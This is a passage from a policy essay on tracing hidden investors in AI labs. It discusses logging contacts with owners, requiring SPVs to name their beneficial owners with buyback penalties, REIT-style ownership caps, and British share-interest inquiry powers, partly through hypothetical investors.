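Another question on the form is whether 10% or more of the voting stock is held in nominees' names that don't identify the beneficial owner. At a listed company, the answer is almost always yes. The agency then has to rely heavily on the same public reports as everyone else, which leave a $32 billion gap at Anthropic.

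The best idea to borrow from this system is its control over contact with owners. The agency can require a company to approve and log its foreign owners' visits and communications. A lab could do the same for all its investors and the sponsors of their vehicles, without waiting for a government order. It would have a record if a sponsor like Kahlon kept asking the finance chief about chip orders. Keeping the log would take some staff time and annoy investors who are used to informal calls.

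The full review is far more burdensome, because it can take months of negotiation and may require new directors with clearances. It is also meant to protect classified information, and a lab's model weights are not normally classified. Extending it to every leading lab would take a new law or a contract condition, and critics could fairly ask why a 5% investor in a chatbot company should face the same checks as one in a missile maker.

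### Making each SPV name its investors

A private lab can decide whether to let an SPV onto its share ledger, a power that a listed lab mostly lacks. Of the three labs, only OpenAI could still use it.

Suppose OpenAI agrees to record Birch on three conditions. First, Birch must name everyone with an interest in it, however small and through however many companies. Second, it must report any change within ten days, and its sponsor must certify the full list once a year. Third, if the sponsor or an investor lies, OpenAI may buy back the shares behind that investor's interest at the original price.

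Carl's 10% would count under these terms, although bank rules and the old federal register did not cover stakes that small. If Birch hid him and OpenAI found out when the shares were worth $300 each, OpenAI could buy back 1,000 of Birch's shares at $100 each. Carl would lose a gain of $200,000, and the other nine investors would keep theirs. Taking all of Birch's shares would frighten sponsors more but would punish people who had done nothing wrong. A court might refuse to enforce a buyback so far below the market price if it saw the term as a penalty.

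Listed US property trusts already use something similar. Tax law penalises them if too few people own too much of their stock, so their charters typically cap each holder at just under 10%. Shares above the cap pass automatically to a trust that benefits a charity, and the buyer loses any profit on them.

If the naming duty had applied to SpaceX, it would have produced most of the Tomales Bay list years before a court unsealed it. It would also have forced HAL9001, the Delaware company with $10 million from an unknown source, to name a person or stay out. But the duty helps only a lab that is prepared to act on the names. Kahlon had the list all along, and SpaceX could have asked him for it. If his testimony about offshore vehicles is right, SpaceX might not have wanted the names on file.

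At Anthropic, this duty would have caught the first resales by the FTX vehicles. The third layer would have appeared only if each vehicle had to impose the same duty on the next. Robinhood could have complied because it had checked every customer, but the vehicle behind a freely traded token could not, because it doesn't know who owns the wallets.

A lab's control over its owners is weakest when a holder signs a forward contract and tells nobody. Axios noted that some of the SPVs claiming access to Anthropic were on file with the SEC. A lab could start by searching those filings for vehicles it doesn't recognise, though a careful sponsor would keep the lab's name out of the vehicle's name.

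The work is manageable, because thirty vehicles with 100 investors each would give a lab 3,000 names, most of which the vehicles' administrators have already collected. The lab would need a small team to check the names and would have to protect a list of wealthy people's investments from hackers. It could also no longer claim ignorance if the SEC questioned its count of record holders.

Sponsors who have promised their investors confidentiality would object, and some would use forward contracts instead. Like any disclosure rule, the duty would also fail against a stand-in such as Carl's cousin unless someone discovered the arrangement.

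OpenAI doesn't have long to use such a rule, since it may list in the first half of 2027. The duty could last through the lock-up, but after that Birch could sell to anyone on the exchange.

British law offers a model for the period after a listing. A public company can write to anyone it believes has an interest in its shares and demand to know who else does. By questioning each holder it finds, it can trace ownership from a nominee to a fund and then to a person. A court can freeze the shares of someone who won't answer, and many companies' rules let them suspend that holder's votes and dividends without going to court.

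US law gives companies no equivalent power. A lab could write one into its charter before listing, but at Anthropic the usual sanctions, loss of votes and dividends, would have little effect, because Class A votes decide very little and Mowshowitz notes that there will be no dividends. To put real pressure on the holder, the company would have to block sales of the shares, and even British companies' own rules usually allow a genuine sale on the exchange. So a hidden owner could ignore the company's letter, sell, and keep the profit.
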